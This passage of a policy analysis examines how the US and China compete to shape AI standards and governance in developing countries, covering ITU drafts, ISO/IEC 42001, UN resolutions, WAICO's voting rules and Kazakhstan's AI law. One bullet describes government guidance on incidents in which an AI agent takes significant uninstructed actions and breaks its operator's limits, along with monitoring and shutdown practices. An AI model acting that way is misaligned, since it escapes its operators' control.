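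The same study group continued to advance less controversial surveillance standards. In March 2019 it had agreed three, on using big data in surveillance, on cloud platforms and on the architecture of "intelligent" surveillance systems (ITU, 2019). At the meeting where the face-recognition work ended, it sent three more forward for fast approval, on software-defined cameras, edge computing (processing video near the camera) and tests for surveillance networks (ITU, 2021). A standard for high-definition 5G surveillance cameras followed in December 2022. ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) names five supporters, all Chinese: Huawei, Dahua, China Telecom, China Mobile and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. In 2025 a draft on recognising vehicles was still in the fast approval process, though with low priority, according to the entry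 for ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems*.

Chinese companies thus failed to get the most politically sensitive text approved, but they did get much of the related technical material through. The project never produced an ITU face-recognition standard for recipients to use. Experts told the *Financial Times* that developing countries commonly turn the approved texts into policy, but confirming this would require a search of national standards catalogues and tenders.

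Governments bought surveillance technology before the standards were set. Chinese police platforms had already spread widely by 2019. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* noted Uganda's purchase of Huawei cameras, and the country's police started using facial recognition without an ITU standard.

International work on face-recognition standards continued after the ITU draft was stopped. IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, authorised its own project in December 2020 and published the standard in March 2023 (IEEE, 2023). There is no public link between that project and the companies behind the ITU draft, but a supplier whose proposal fails in one standards organisation can often take it to another.

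### New IP

The Internet Protocol is the set of rules networks use to address and forward data. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed a replacement, "New IP", to an ITU advisory group. They wanted the ITU to take the lead and accept responsibility for a "top-down design for the future network", a phrase quoted by ETNO, the association of European telecom operators.

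Much of the dispute was about which organisation should write internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of them today. Engineers take part in it as individuals, and governments have no vote. By contrast, the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are governments. Huawei argued that the existing protocol had design shortcomings and would not meet the needs of future applications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Huawei's Global Advancement of Alternative Internet Protocols*.

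The IETF and the Internet Society disagreed with Huawei. According to IDSA's *New Internet Protocol*, the Internet Society replied that engineers had built the current protocol precisely to connect different kinds of network. Other bodies were already studying many of the problems that Huawei listed. European operators also opposed the proposal. Some critics feared that a new design would make it easier for governments to control traffic, but Huawei denied this.

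The supporters later presented a similar programme as "future vertical communication networks", and in December 2020 they submitted a paper to the ITU on the "fundamental differences" between the two. On 18 December, 116 delegates from 34 countries met to decide whether to create two new areas of work. ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) records that delegates did not agree on the wording, on creating the new areas, on consulting governments or on continuing the discussion. They also declined to support the chairman's suggestion of a joint session with the IETF.

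Recipients therefore had no New IP standard to adopt. Huawei has since marketed extra functions for the existing protocol as "IPv6+", and telephone companies can install these without waiting for the ITU.

China lost this contest despite the number of Chinese delegates and proposals. According to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, China sends the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, and Huawei has reportedly submitted some 2,000 proposals. But a determined minority can block a text where decisions need consensus. A large delegation helps more with a text that nobody cares enough to oppose, such as one on how cameras send video to a server.

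### Who takes part

Developing countries could use the same blocking power, but many do not take part in the meetings. The 34 countries at the New IP meeting were fewer than a fifth of the ITU's members. Roughly 40 countries vote in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, while ISO has more than 170 members. India is active in the committee, but only a handful of African countries participate. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the committee's secretariat.

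The people who organise the drafting come from even fewer places. In March 2019 the ITU study group appointed five people to lead or help lead work on AI, surveillance, multimedia services and distributed ledgers. At least four of them came from Chinese organisations: China Telecom, ZTE, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. At the same meeting Sarra Rebhi of Tunisia became a vice-chair of the whole group, which is a senior position, but a vice-chair has less control over the wording of a particular standard than the person running its drafting sessions.

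Work on testing advanced AI is similarly concentrated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the EU and Japan, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Kenya is the only African member and the only developing country apart from Singapore, whose status as one is debatable. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) also lists Kenya as a founding member of WAICO, which has its own mandate to align standards. Kenya may therefore have access to both sides' drafts, though it would need enough staff to read them.

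These figures probably overstate real participation, because a country can belong to a committee and vote for a text that nobody in its government has had time to study.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To meet it, organisations that build or use AI must make someone responsible for each system, assess its risks and its effects on people, choose safeguards, check whether these work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

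The certificate covers a management process. It sets no maximum error rate and no list of questions a chatbot must refuse. A certified company with a proper process for finding and handling faults could still sell a Ugandan ministry an assistant that performs badly in Luganda. A ministry that wants a minimum level of performance has to write it into the contract.

This flexibility makes the standard acceptable to suppliers operating under very different regulatory models. Amazon's and Alibaba's cloud businesses have both obtained certification, and China has adopted the text as a national standard. If a recipient government requires ISO/IEC 42001, it is hard to call the result either American or Chinese influence.

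### Chinese and American efforts

China's government says in its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan that it wants to work through existing international bodies. The plan proposes more dialogue between national standards bodies and faster work at the ITU, ISO and IEC on security, industrial uses and ethics, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). China is well organised for this because the China Electronics Standardization Institute, one of the backers of the 5G camera standard, runs the secretariats of the national committees that mirror the ISO/IEC committees on AI and cybersecurity.

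The plan also covers infrastructure for developing countries, including a "unified computing power standards system" and standards for the energy and water that AI uses. A common way to describe and connect computing power could help a small country combine chips from several makers. It would also help Huawei sell chips to customers who now rely on Nvidia's software.

Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing capacity for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The invitation came during a summit in Geneva at which the ITU also held a workshop on its own benchmarking work. Separately, the ITU has published a standard for assessing such models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes a workflow of analysing what the assessment needs, preparing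 the test environment and data, testing the model, analysing the results and perhaps publishing them.

A workflow like that doesn't specify the test questions, which determine which models do well. A Kenyan laboratory could use it to test Swahili medical advice, and a Chinese laboratory could use it to test whether answers comply with China's content rules. If a pooled collection of tests came mostly from Chinese institutes, a ministry that required a high score on it could import Chinese priorities without noticing. But pooling could also give African and Asian laboratories their first chance to get local tests into wide use. The outcome will depend on who contributes the tests, and the initiative is too new to judge.

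The American effort concentrates on AI agents. NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its testing centre, CAISI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards combined with American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

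The White House presented the initiative at the AI summit in New Delhi as part of its offer to other countries. As MeriTalk reported, the White House described the American "stack" as including standards, yet Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States wanted to work with local technology "rather than imposing global standards". The two positions are compatible if other countries adopt American conventions because the products in the stack use them, without any government imposing them.

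NIST's work since then has mostly consisted of guidance and drafts:

- Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a series on how to identify an agent and control what it is allowed to do.
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits. They include monitoring, shutting the activity down and notifying the government. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
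- In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, for use in later standards. It is open for comment until 18 December.

Anyone may use these documents, though American institutions wrote them for American conditions. A ministry in another country that copied the incident practices would have to decide which domestic authority a company should notify, and some countries have no suitable authority.

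### One tender, two packages

Suppose a transport ministry wants AI for its bus stations. An assistant will answer passengers' questions and change their bookings, and cameras will match faces to tickets. The table lists the standards each supplier would probably propose. Neither list is compulsory, and real bids would vary.

| Part of the contract | American package | Chinese package |
|---|---|---|
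| Cybersecurity | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | China's graded protection standards |
| Managing the AI | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001, in its Chinese national version |
| Testing the model | The supplier's own tests, perhaps with methods from NIST | The ITU assessment standard, perhaps with CAICT's tests |
| Connecting the assistant to the booking system | Model Context Protocol, with NIST guidance on agent identity | Model Context Protocol or the supplier's own interface |
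| Cameras and face matching | NIST's face-recognition tests and an industry standard for connecting cameras | ITU surveillance standards, Chinese police video standards and a Chinese standard on facial data |

The American column fits what Commerce looks for in selecting packages. The two columns overlap on ISO/IEC 42001 and possibly on the connection to the booking system. They differ most on cameras, where the Chinese standards could affect passengers in opposite ways.

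The surveillance research group IPVM found a code for ethnicity in one of China's police video standards and named Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview among the standard's authors, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. Dahua denied involvement. A system built to that standard might come with a field for ethnicity even if the ministry buying it never asked for one.

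China's 2022 standard on facial data is more protective. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard requires operators to offer another means of identification and bars them from identifying children under 14 by their faces. Under these rules, passengers could board without a face scan. A Chinese company has no general duty to follow the standard abroad, so the ministry would have to ask for it. The ministry could also put the same two requirements in a contract with an American company.

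If the ministry requires a named American or Chinese standard, it may exclude the other bidder before comparing prices. Adding "or an equivalent that protects passengers at least as well" lets both compete, but a ministry official then has to judge whether the two standards are equivalent.

### Written standards and installed products

The Model Context Protocol in the table came from Anthropic, not from a government or formal standards body. The company introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems such as calendars and databases, and other companies, including Chinese ones, built it into their products. A ministry that buys an AI assistant may therefore adopt the protocol without any official having voted on it or considered an alternative.

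A company that wants particular words in an ITU standard has to present a draft, answer objections and win agreement, so opponents have a chance to stop it, as they did with facial recognition and New IP. A company with a popular product instead needs customers, and once it has them, competitors have a reason to make their own products compatible. The people who maintain the product's interface can later change it for everyone. In July 2026, for example, a new version of the Model Context Protocol changed how programs find and connect to one another (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, 2026). A ministry's engineers could update their system or stay on the older version and risk losing compatibility.

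A regulation that cites a technical standard stays in force after the supplier leaves, but a convention that arrived with a product can disappear when the ministry replaces the product, unless other systems have come to depend on it. Researchers can look for influence over written rules by comparing a standard with the regulation that cites it. To find influence through products, they would have to examine contracts, default settings and how data is stored.

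The distinction also affects what a recipient can do. It can oppose an unwelcome draft standard by sending a delegate or joining other governments in objecting. Its best chance to resist an unwelcome product convention is before it signs the contract, when it can make the bidder demonstrate connecting a rival's camera or moving the booking records to another system.

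## UN bodies, the Shanghai organisation and the American coalitions

A ministry that wants to block a foreign draft standard needs support from other governments, as does a supplier that wants it approved. Both can seek that support at the UN, where every country has a vote but few decisions are binding. China has also founded a treaty organisation, WAICO, and the United States has formed looser coalitions around supply chains and economic growth. A supplier can use any of these forums to gather support for wording that ministries may later copy into national rules.

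### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, and China was one of its more than 120 sponsors. China led the second, in July, and the United States sponsored it in turn. Both texts cover only non-military AI and consist of recommendations. They share a good deal of language, and the drafters of the Chinese text reaffirmed the American one by number. The main differences are these:

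| Subject | American-led text, March 2024 | Chinese-led text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | States should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights, but there is no call to stop using any system |
| National choice | Countries keep their own approaches to regulation | Help should fit each country's needs, policies and priorities |
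| Testing and incidents | Encourages testing before deployment and ways to report incidents afterwards | Lists testing as a stage in a system's life, but does not ask for it |
| Capacity building | One subject among several | The main subject, including training, finance, joint laboratories and technology transfer on agreed terms |

The American text goes further on rights than the Chinese one. Under the American text, a police force should switch off its cameras if they cannot operate within human rights law. The Chinese text contains only a general duty to respect rights, which the same police force might say it already fulfils. Neither text specifies who would decide whether the force is complying.

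Basu describes the Chinese resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the draft reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). The closest wording is a repeated phrase about national needs, policies and priorities. A government could quote that phrase when resisting a donor that wanted it to pass a particular law, but it could just as well quote the American text's respect for national approaches.

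The Chinese text also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and China regards those controls as discriminatory. The American government could accept the phrase because it considers the controls a lawful security measure and because no one can enforce the phrase. The United States was not among the 28 governments that sponsored the draft of 25 June 2024, but it became a sponsor before the Assembly adopted the text on 1 July. Sponsoring the resolution required little of it and made it look cooperative on a subject developing countries cared about.

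### The Group of Friends

At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of governments interested in one subject. It cannot adopt binding decisions. According to Basu, China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which brings together about 80 countries and UN bodies. The group holds seminars and other events.

Basu also writes that this group tabled the Chinese resolution, but the group first met in December 2024, five months after the Assembly adopted the text. The resolution more likely helped China form the group. Governments had already agreed that capacity building deserved more cooperation, so China could invite them to discuss how to do it.

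The group's main value to China is probably practical. When a new UN text on AI is being negotiated, Chinese diplomats already know which officials in 80 countries handle the subject and what they want. Having Zambia as co-chair also makes the group look less like a Chinese project. The seminars may be a useful source of information for a small mission in New York where two or three people cover all economic issues. But attending them does not commit a government to China's position, and no published record shows members changing their votes after joining.

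### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution, again without a vote. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two can have the same nationality.

The agreement broke down over the appointments. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Many American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. About 70 countries did not vote. The United States was isolated on this question, but the vote is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because governments that often oppose China voted the same way as China.

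Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel. When they presented its first report in July, they declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work, Tanner and colleagues report. Before its second annual report, the panel will publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The brief on instruments could be the most useful for a ministry choosing between regulatory models, since the suppliers of those models seldom publish evidence against them.

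The Global Dialogue was the first AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and campaigners. At its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, participants discussed opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on children's safety and asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

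The United States took part at working level in the meeting where the panel presented its report, although it had voted against the panel's members five months earlier. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

Governments did not negotiate binding rules in Geneva, and no treaty is planned. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts saw the session as developing countries' first real opportunity to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The experts also pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Developing countries therefore have little time to use the Dialogue to change anything.

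American companies are more prominent at the UN than their government is. In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. At its meetings, the president of Togo could also discuss a data centre with the head of Nvidia without an American diplomat present.

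### Why the United States rejects global governance

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that free citizens, cooperating statesmen and independent nations would make better use of the technology than bureaucratic management would. He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future under bureaucracies and central control.

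The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also says that many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It calls for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. When the United States voted against the scientific panel, its representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

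The complaint about Chinese companies has some basis, since they did write many of the ITU's surveillance drafts. But the facial-recognition and New IP projects failed when other participants objected, and a government can only object if it takes part. Basu notes that the United States nonetheless withdrew in early 2026 from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates help with cybersecurity. China belonged to neither group, so it is very unlikely to have gained control of them.

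Calling the panel an overreach is harder to defend, because its members can only assess evidence and the chairs would not even recommend a policy. An American official could answer that scientific advice often leads to regulation. The UN's climate panel, for example, began work in 1988, and governments agreed a climate treaty four years later. A government that opposes a treaty could reasonably worry about this, but the same worry applies to any credible scientific body, including one run by the United States.

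The growth argument may appeal to some developing countries. A government with little AI in its hospitals could lose more from a slow approval process than from light rules, especially if the rules were written with Silicon Valley in mind. But the UN has not proposed an approval process, and at the Dialogue governments mostly asked for computing power and training, which would speed up adoption.

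The American government also makes exceptions. In a September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed an international system that would use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The government seems to object mainly to bodies that might tell American companies what to do, and less to international cooperation on AI in general.

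China and the United States both appeal to sovereignty. Chinese diplomats mainly mean that no government should press another to adopt its political system or values, while American officials mainly mean that no international body should constrain a nation's companies. Either position makes it hard to agree on a safety rule that binds both countries, and a developing country that wanted such a rule would get little help from either supplier.

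### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the American alternative for supply chains, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in early 2026. Ten more joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. That brought the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than 12 affiliate countries also took part, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

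Signatories say they want to cooperate on supply chains and avoid depending on suppliers that could coerce them. They do not have to pass an AI law or remove Chinese equipment. Several of the developing countries that have joined are useful to the supply chain. Chile and Argentina mine lithium, and Panama controls a canal that carries much American trade. A low-income country with no critical minerals, chip factories or major port has much less to offer, and none of the ten countries and organisations that joined in June is African.

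The first funded project is in Panama. On 1 July 2026 the State Department invited bids for up to three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million, to be paid from money Congress had set aside for chip supply chains. The winning organisations would build a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and who is shipping them, so that trusted cargo can clear customs faster. The pilot will work with Panama's ports and customs authority. If it succeeds, the department plans to extend it to other Pax Silica members.

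This could change how a government works without any new law. Panamanian customs officers would check shipments against an American-funded database, which would give exporters elsewhere a reason to supply the data it requires. The same records could help the United States find smuggled chips. But the database would affect trade controls, not whether a hospital tests its diagnostic software.

The AI Opportunity Partnership is closer to AI governance. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. They did not create an organisation with its own council or dues. If one of the 34 later passed a strict AI law, the others could complain, but it would not be breaking a treaty.

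The statement could still affect decisions inside a government. Suppose a health ministry proposes compulsory testing for diagnostic software, and the trade ministry objects that the country has just promised its partners a pro-growth approach. If the proposal is then dropped, the American coalition may have helped to prevent a rule, but most of the evidence would be in internal papers and none in published laws.

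### Who has joined WAICO

WAICO is a more formal organisation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with representatives of 28 other countries, and Guterres attended. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for public-sector management and innovation.

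Five more countries signed in Beijing on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan and Vietnam used their embassies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, names 37 members, adding Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania:

- **Asia and Russia:** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.
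- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- **Europe:** Belarus, Georgia and Serbia.

By 9 November the number had risen to 38, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who did not name the newest member. The business news outlet Yicai carried his briefing in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

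A Chinese research centre quoted by SESEC estimated that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. India, Nigeria and Egypt, three of the largest developing countries, are not among the 37.

The Chinese government calls these countries "founding members", but signing usually only expresses an intention to join. The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it, or formally accept it as binding. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026. China was the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). No second ratification had been reported by early December.

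Two more ratifications could come quickly from governments with compliant legislatures. Brazil and Kenya need parliamentary approval for treaties like this one, and that may take much longer. WAICO could therefore adopt its first rules of procedure and appoint its staff before some of its largest democracies have a vote.

### What the founding agreement provides

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Under Article 2, WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", to bridge the AI divide, and to deal with AI's risks together. The quoted phrase is very close to one in China's 2024 resolution. The United States sponsored that resolution, which was a recommendation, but has not signed the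 WAICO treaty.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and tasks it with matching countries that need AI to those that can supply it, cooperating on capacity building, supporting research and open-source AI, and working with the UN and other organisations. WAICO is also to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

That last function is the most likely to affect domestic law, although the agreement does not give WAICO express power to make laws for its members. If the organisation set up a working group on safety testing, Chinese specialists might write most of the first draft, because they have the most experience and the largest budget. If the Council then approved the draft as guidance, a ministry in Lesotho could copy it into a regulation. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles, but members would have to accept a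 much stronger role for it than Article 3 describes.

Other commitments would limit alignment. Serbia, for example, is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the EU's AI Act if it joined. It could still use a WAICO testing guide compatible with the Act, but could not replace the Act with Chinese rules.

Members seem to want different things from the organisation. SESEC lists capacity building as the first work priority, followed by matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) instead lists standards, interoperability and open source as the main functions. The RCC is a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, and six of the 29 original signatories belong to it. A Russian official hoping to sell AI systems in Central Asia may care more about common standards than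 about places on a course in Shanghai.

WAICO has two organs, a Council on which every member sits and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual session, taking geographical balance into account, and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any country may apply to join, and the Council decides whether to admit it. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

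### How many votes a decision needs

Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the members must attend before the Council can decide anything. The Council then tries to reach consensus. If it cannot agree "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that with 29 members, any 13 votes in favour would carry a decision. The correct number is 14 if the minimum number of members attend and all of them vote. Two-thirds of the 29 members must attend, which means at least 20, and two-thirds of those 20 must vote in favour, which means at least 14.

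| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions can lower these numbers. In the UN General Assembly, a member that abstains counts as present but not as voting. If WAICO follows the same practice, and *p* members attend and *a* of them abstain, a decision needs

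2/3 × (*p* − *a*)

votes, rounded up. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 19 vote and 13 in favour are enough, so Magliveras's figure would then be right. With ten abstaining, seven votes would be enough. The Council will probably settle how to treat abstentions in its rules of procedure.

The same point applies to Magliveras's warning that one vote could be enough to carry a decision when WAICO has only three members. Two members would form a quorum, and if only two attended, one vote would carry a decision if the other member abstained but not if it voted against. If all three attended and voted, any two could outvote the third, including China.

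China therefore has no veto under these rules. If all 38 members vote, any 13 could block a proposal, so Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya would need only eight more countries to do so. Because members first try to reach consensus, even a single objector has some bargaining power before a vote. But a government can use these rights only if it sends someone who has read the proposal, and many small governments already struggle to do that at the ITU.

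### Who pays

China's influence may come more from money and staff than from votes. Each member will pay yearly dues on a scale that draws on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. There, countries in the top class pay 50 units, those in the lowest ordinary class pay one unit, and the least developed countries can pay half a unit. If China chose the top class and the other 37 members paid an average of three units each, China would provide about 31% of the dues. The actual share is unknown because the Council has yet to set the scale, and it may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay.

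Companies, individuals, other organisations and governments can contribute as well, and WAICO can earn money from its projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. These rules matter because WAICO will match buyers with sellers. If Huawei helped to pay for the matching platform and then appeared at the top of its list, a ministry looking for a cloud service might reasonably wonder whether the payment had influenced the ranking. Publishing every contribution and the criteria for recommending suppliers would reduce the risk of favouritism.

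Neither WAICO nor the proposed UN Global Fund for AI had a published budget for developing countries by early December.

### Coordination at the UN or unmet demand

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build consensus among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu made this prediction in May 2026, two months before the agreement was signed, when little about the organisation was public. The agreement allows such coordination, since WAICO's functions include aligning governance rules and working with the UN. Magliveras adds that if WAICO produced detailed rules while the UN had none, UN bodies would find those rules hard to ignore.

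So far there is no evidence of such coordination through WAICO. The agreement had not taken effect by early December, so its Council could not have adopted a common position. China also already has the Group of Friends, which suits the purpose better in some ways because it meets at the UN and has about twice as many countries. WAICO's 38 members are only a fifth of the General Assembly. But WAICO would add a permanent staff, a budget and a procedure for agreeing on a text, which could make 38 governments more useful to China than 80 that only attend the same seminars.

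China's government presents WAICO as an answer to unmet demand. Its international state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), described it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The need is real, as governments ranked capacity building first before the Geneva meeting. The number of signatories also supports this view. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but by November 38 countries had signed, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, which deal extensively with both China and the West.

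But need alone does not explain who signed. Of the 27 countries that joined China in sponsoring the draft resolution of June 2024, 14 (52%) are among the 37 named members of WAICO, compared with 22 (13%) of the other 165 UN members. Governments that had supported China's approach early were about four times as likely to sign. Almost all of Africa's 54 countries have very little computing power, but only 13 are on the list. Many signatories were probably already comfortable working with China, so if they vote together in 2027, WAICO may not be the reason.

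The two explanations are compatible. A government may join because it wants training for its engineers, then find that the same organisation asks it to support a text at the UN. If the text barely affects its interests, agreeing is an easy way to stay on good terms with the supplier. A member supporting China on something that hurt the member's own interests would be more surprising, and better evidence for Basu's view.

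WAICO has not yet shown that it can meet the demand either. China already runs courses and AI cooperation centres, including one for BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, and another with Laos. Basu expects WAICO to expand and consolidate this network. If existing courses simply move under WAICO's name, it can report a lot of activity without training anyone new. The same relabelling made the Digital Silk Road look larger than it was. Additional course places, shared computing time or projects designed by Brazil or South Africa would be better signs that WAICO gives members something they could not get from China directly.

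The second session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will be the first good chance to look for coordination. Governments stated their positions before and during the Geneva session, when WAICO did not yet legally exist. Researchers could compare those statements with what the same governments say in New York, and check whether new wording appears among WAICO's members but not among similar countries that stayed out. They would need to exclude phrases that China's partners were already using in 2024.

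## What recipient governments accepted and what they enacted

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement 21 days later. By then its AI law had been in force for more than five months, so neither grouping can have shaped the text parliament passed. Any outside influence on the law must have come through earlier aid, equipment and training, or through foreign laws that the drafters could read for themselves.

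Vietnam, Kenya, Brazil and Malaysia have all signed the WAICO agreement, but their main AI texts predate it.

| Country | Offers accepted | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips for two national supercomputers, language models built on Meta's Llama, a planned $10 billion data centre with an American developer, some Chinese technology | AI law, in force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | A 2024 agreement with Nvidia on a research centre and an AI data centre | AI law, in force since March 2026 |
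| Kenya | Huawei's data centre at Konza, a letter of intent with Microsoft and G42 | National AI Strategy 2025–2030, Data Protection Act of 2019 |
| Brazil | Cloud investment from Microsoft and Alibaba | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| Malaysia | A $2.2 billion cloud and AI investment from Microsoft, data centres that depend on Nvidia chips | Voluntary national guidelines of September 2024 |

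### Kazakhstan's suppliers

Kazakhstan's government made AI a national priority in 2025. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council in May, devoted his annual address to AI in September and created an AI ministry ten days later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the effort partly to the economy. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government hopes to sell AI services as well.

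Most of Kazakhstan's AI technology is American. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are adapted from Llama. In June 2026 the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, a third of the ceiling that the United States later set for Qatar. Construction is under way, and he plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

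ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre, argues that China still dominates Central Asia's digital landscape through its investments and infrastructure. This is compatible with RUSI's account, since a country can have both Chinese telecom equipment and American AI chips. But Kazakhstan's AI law resembles neither Chinese nor American rules, which suggests that the infrastructure did not bring its suppliers' rules with it.

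### Where Kazakhstan's law came from

Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the owner of an AI system decides whether it poses minimal, medium or high risk. The owner must then manage the risks, review them at least once a year, keep documentation and label synthetic images, video, audio and text. The owner of a high-risk system can also apply for a place on a government list of trusted systems, which requires an otherwise optional audit.

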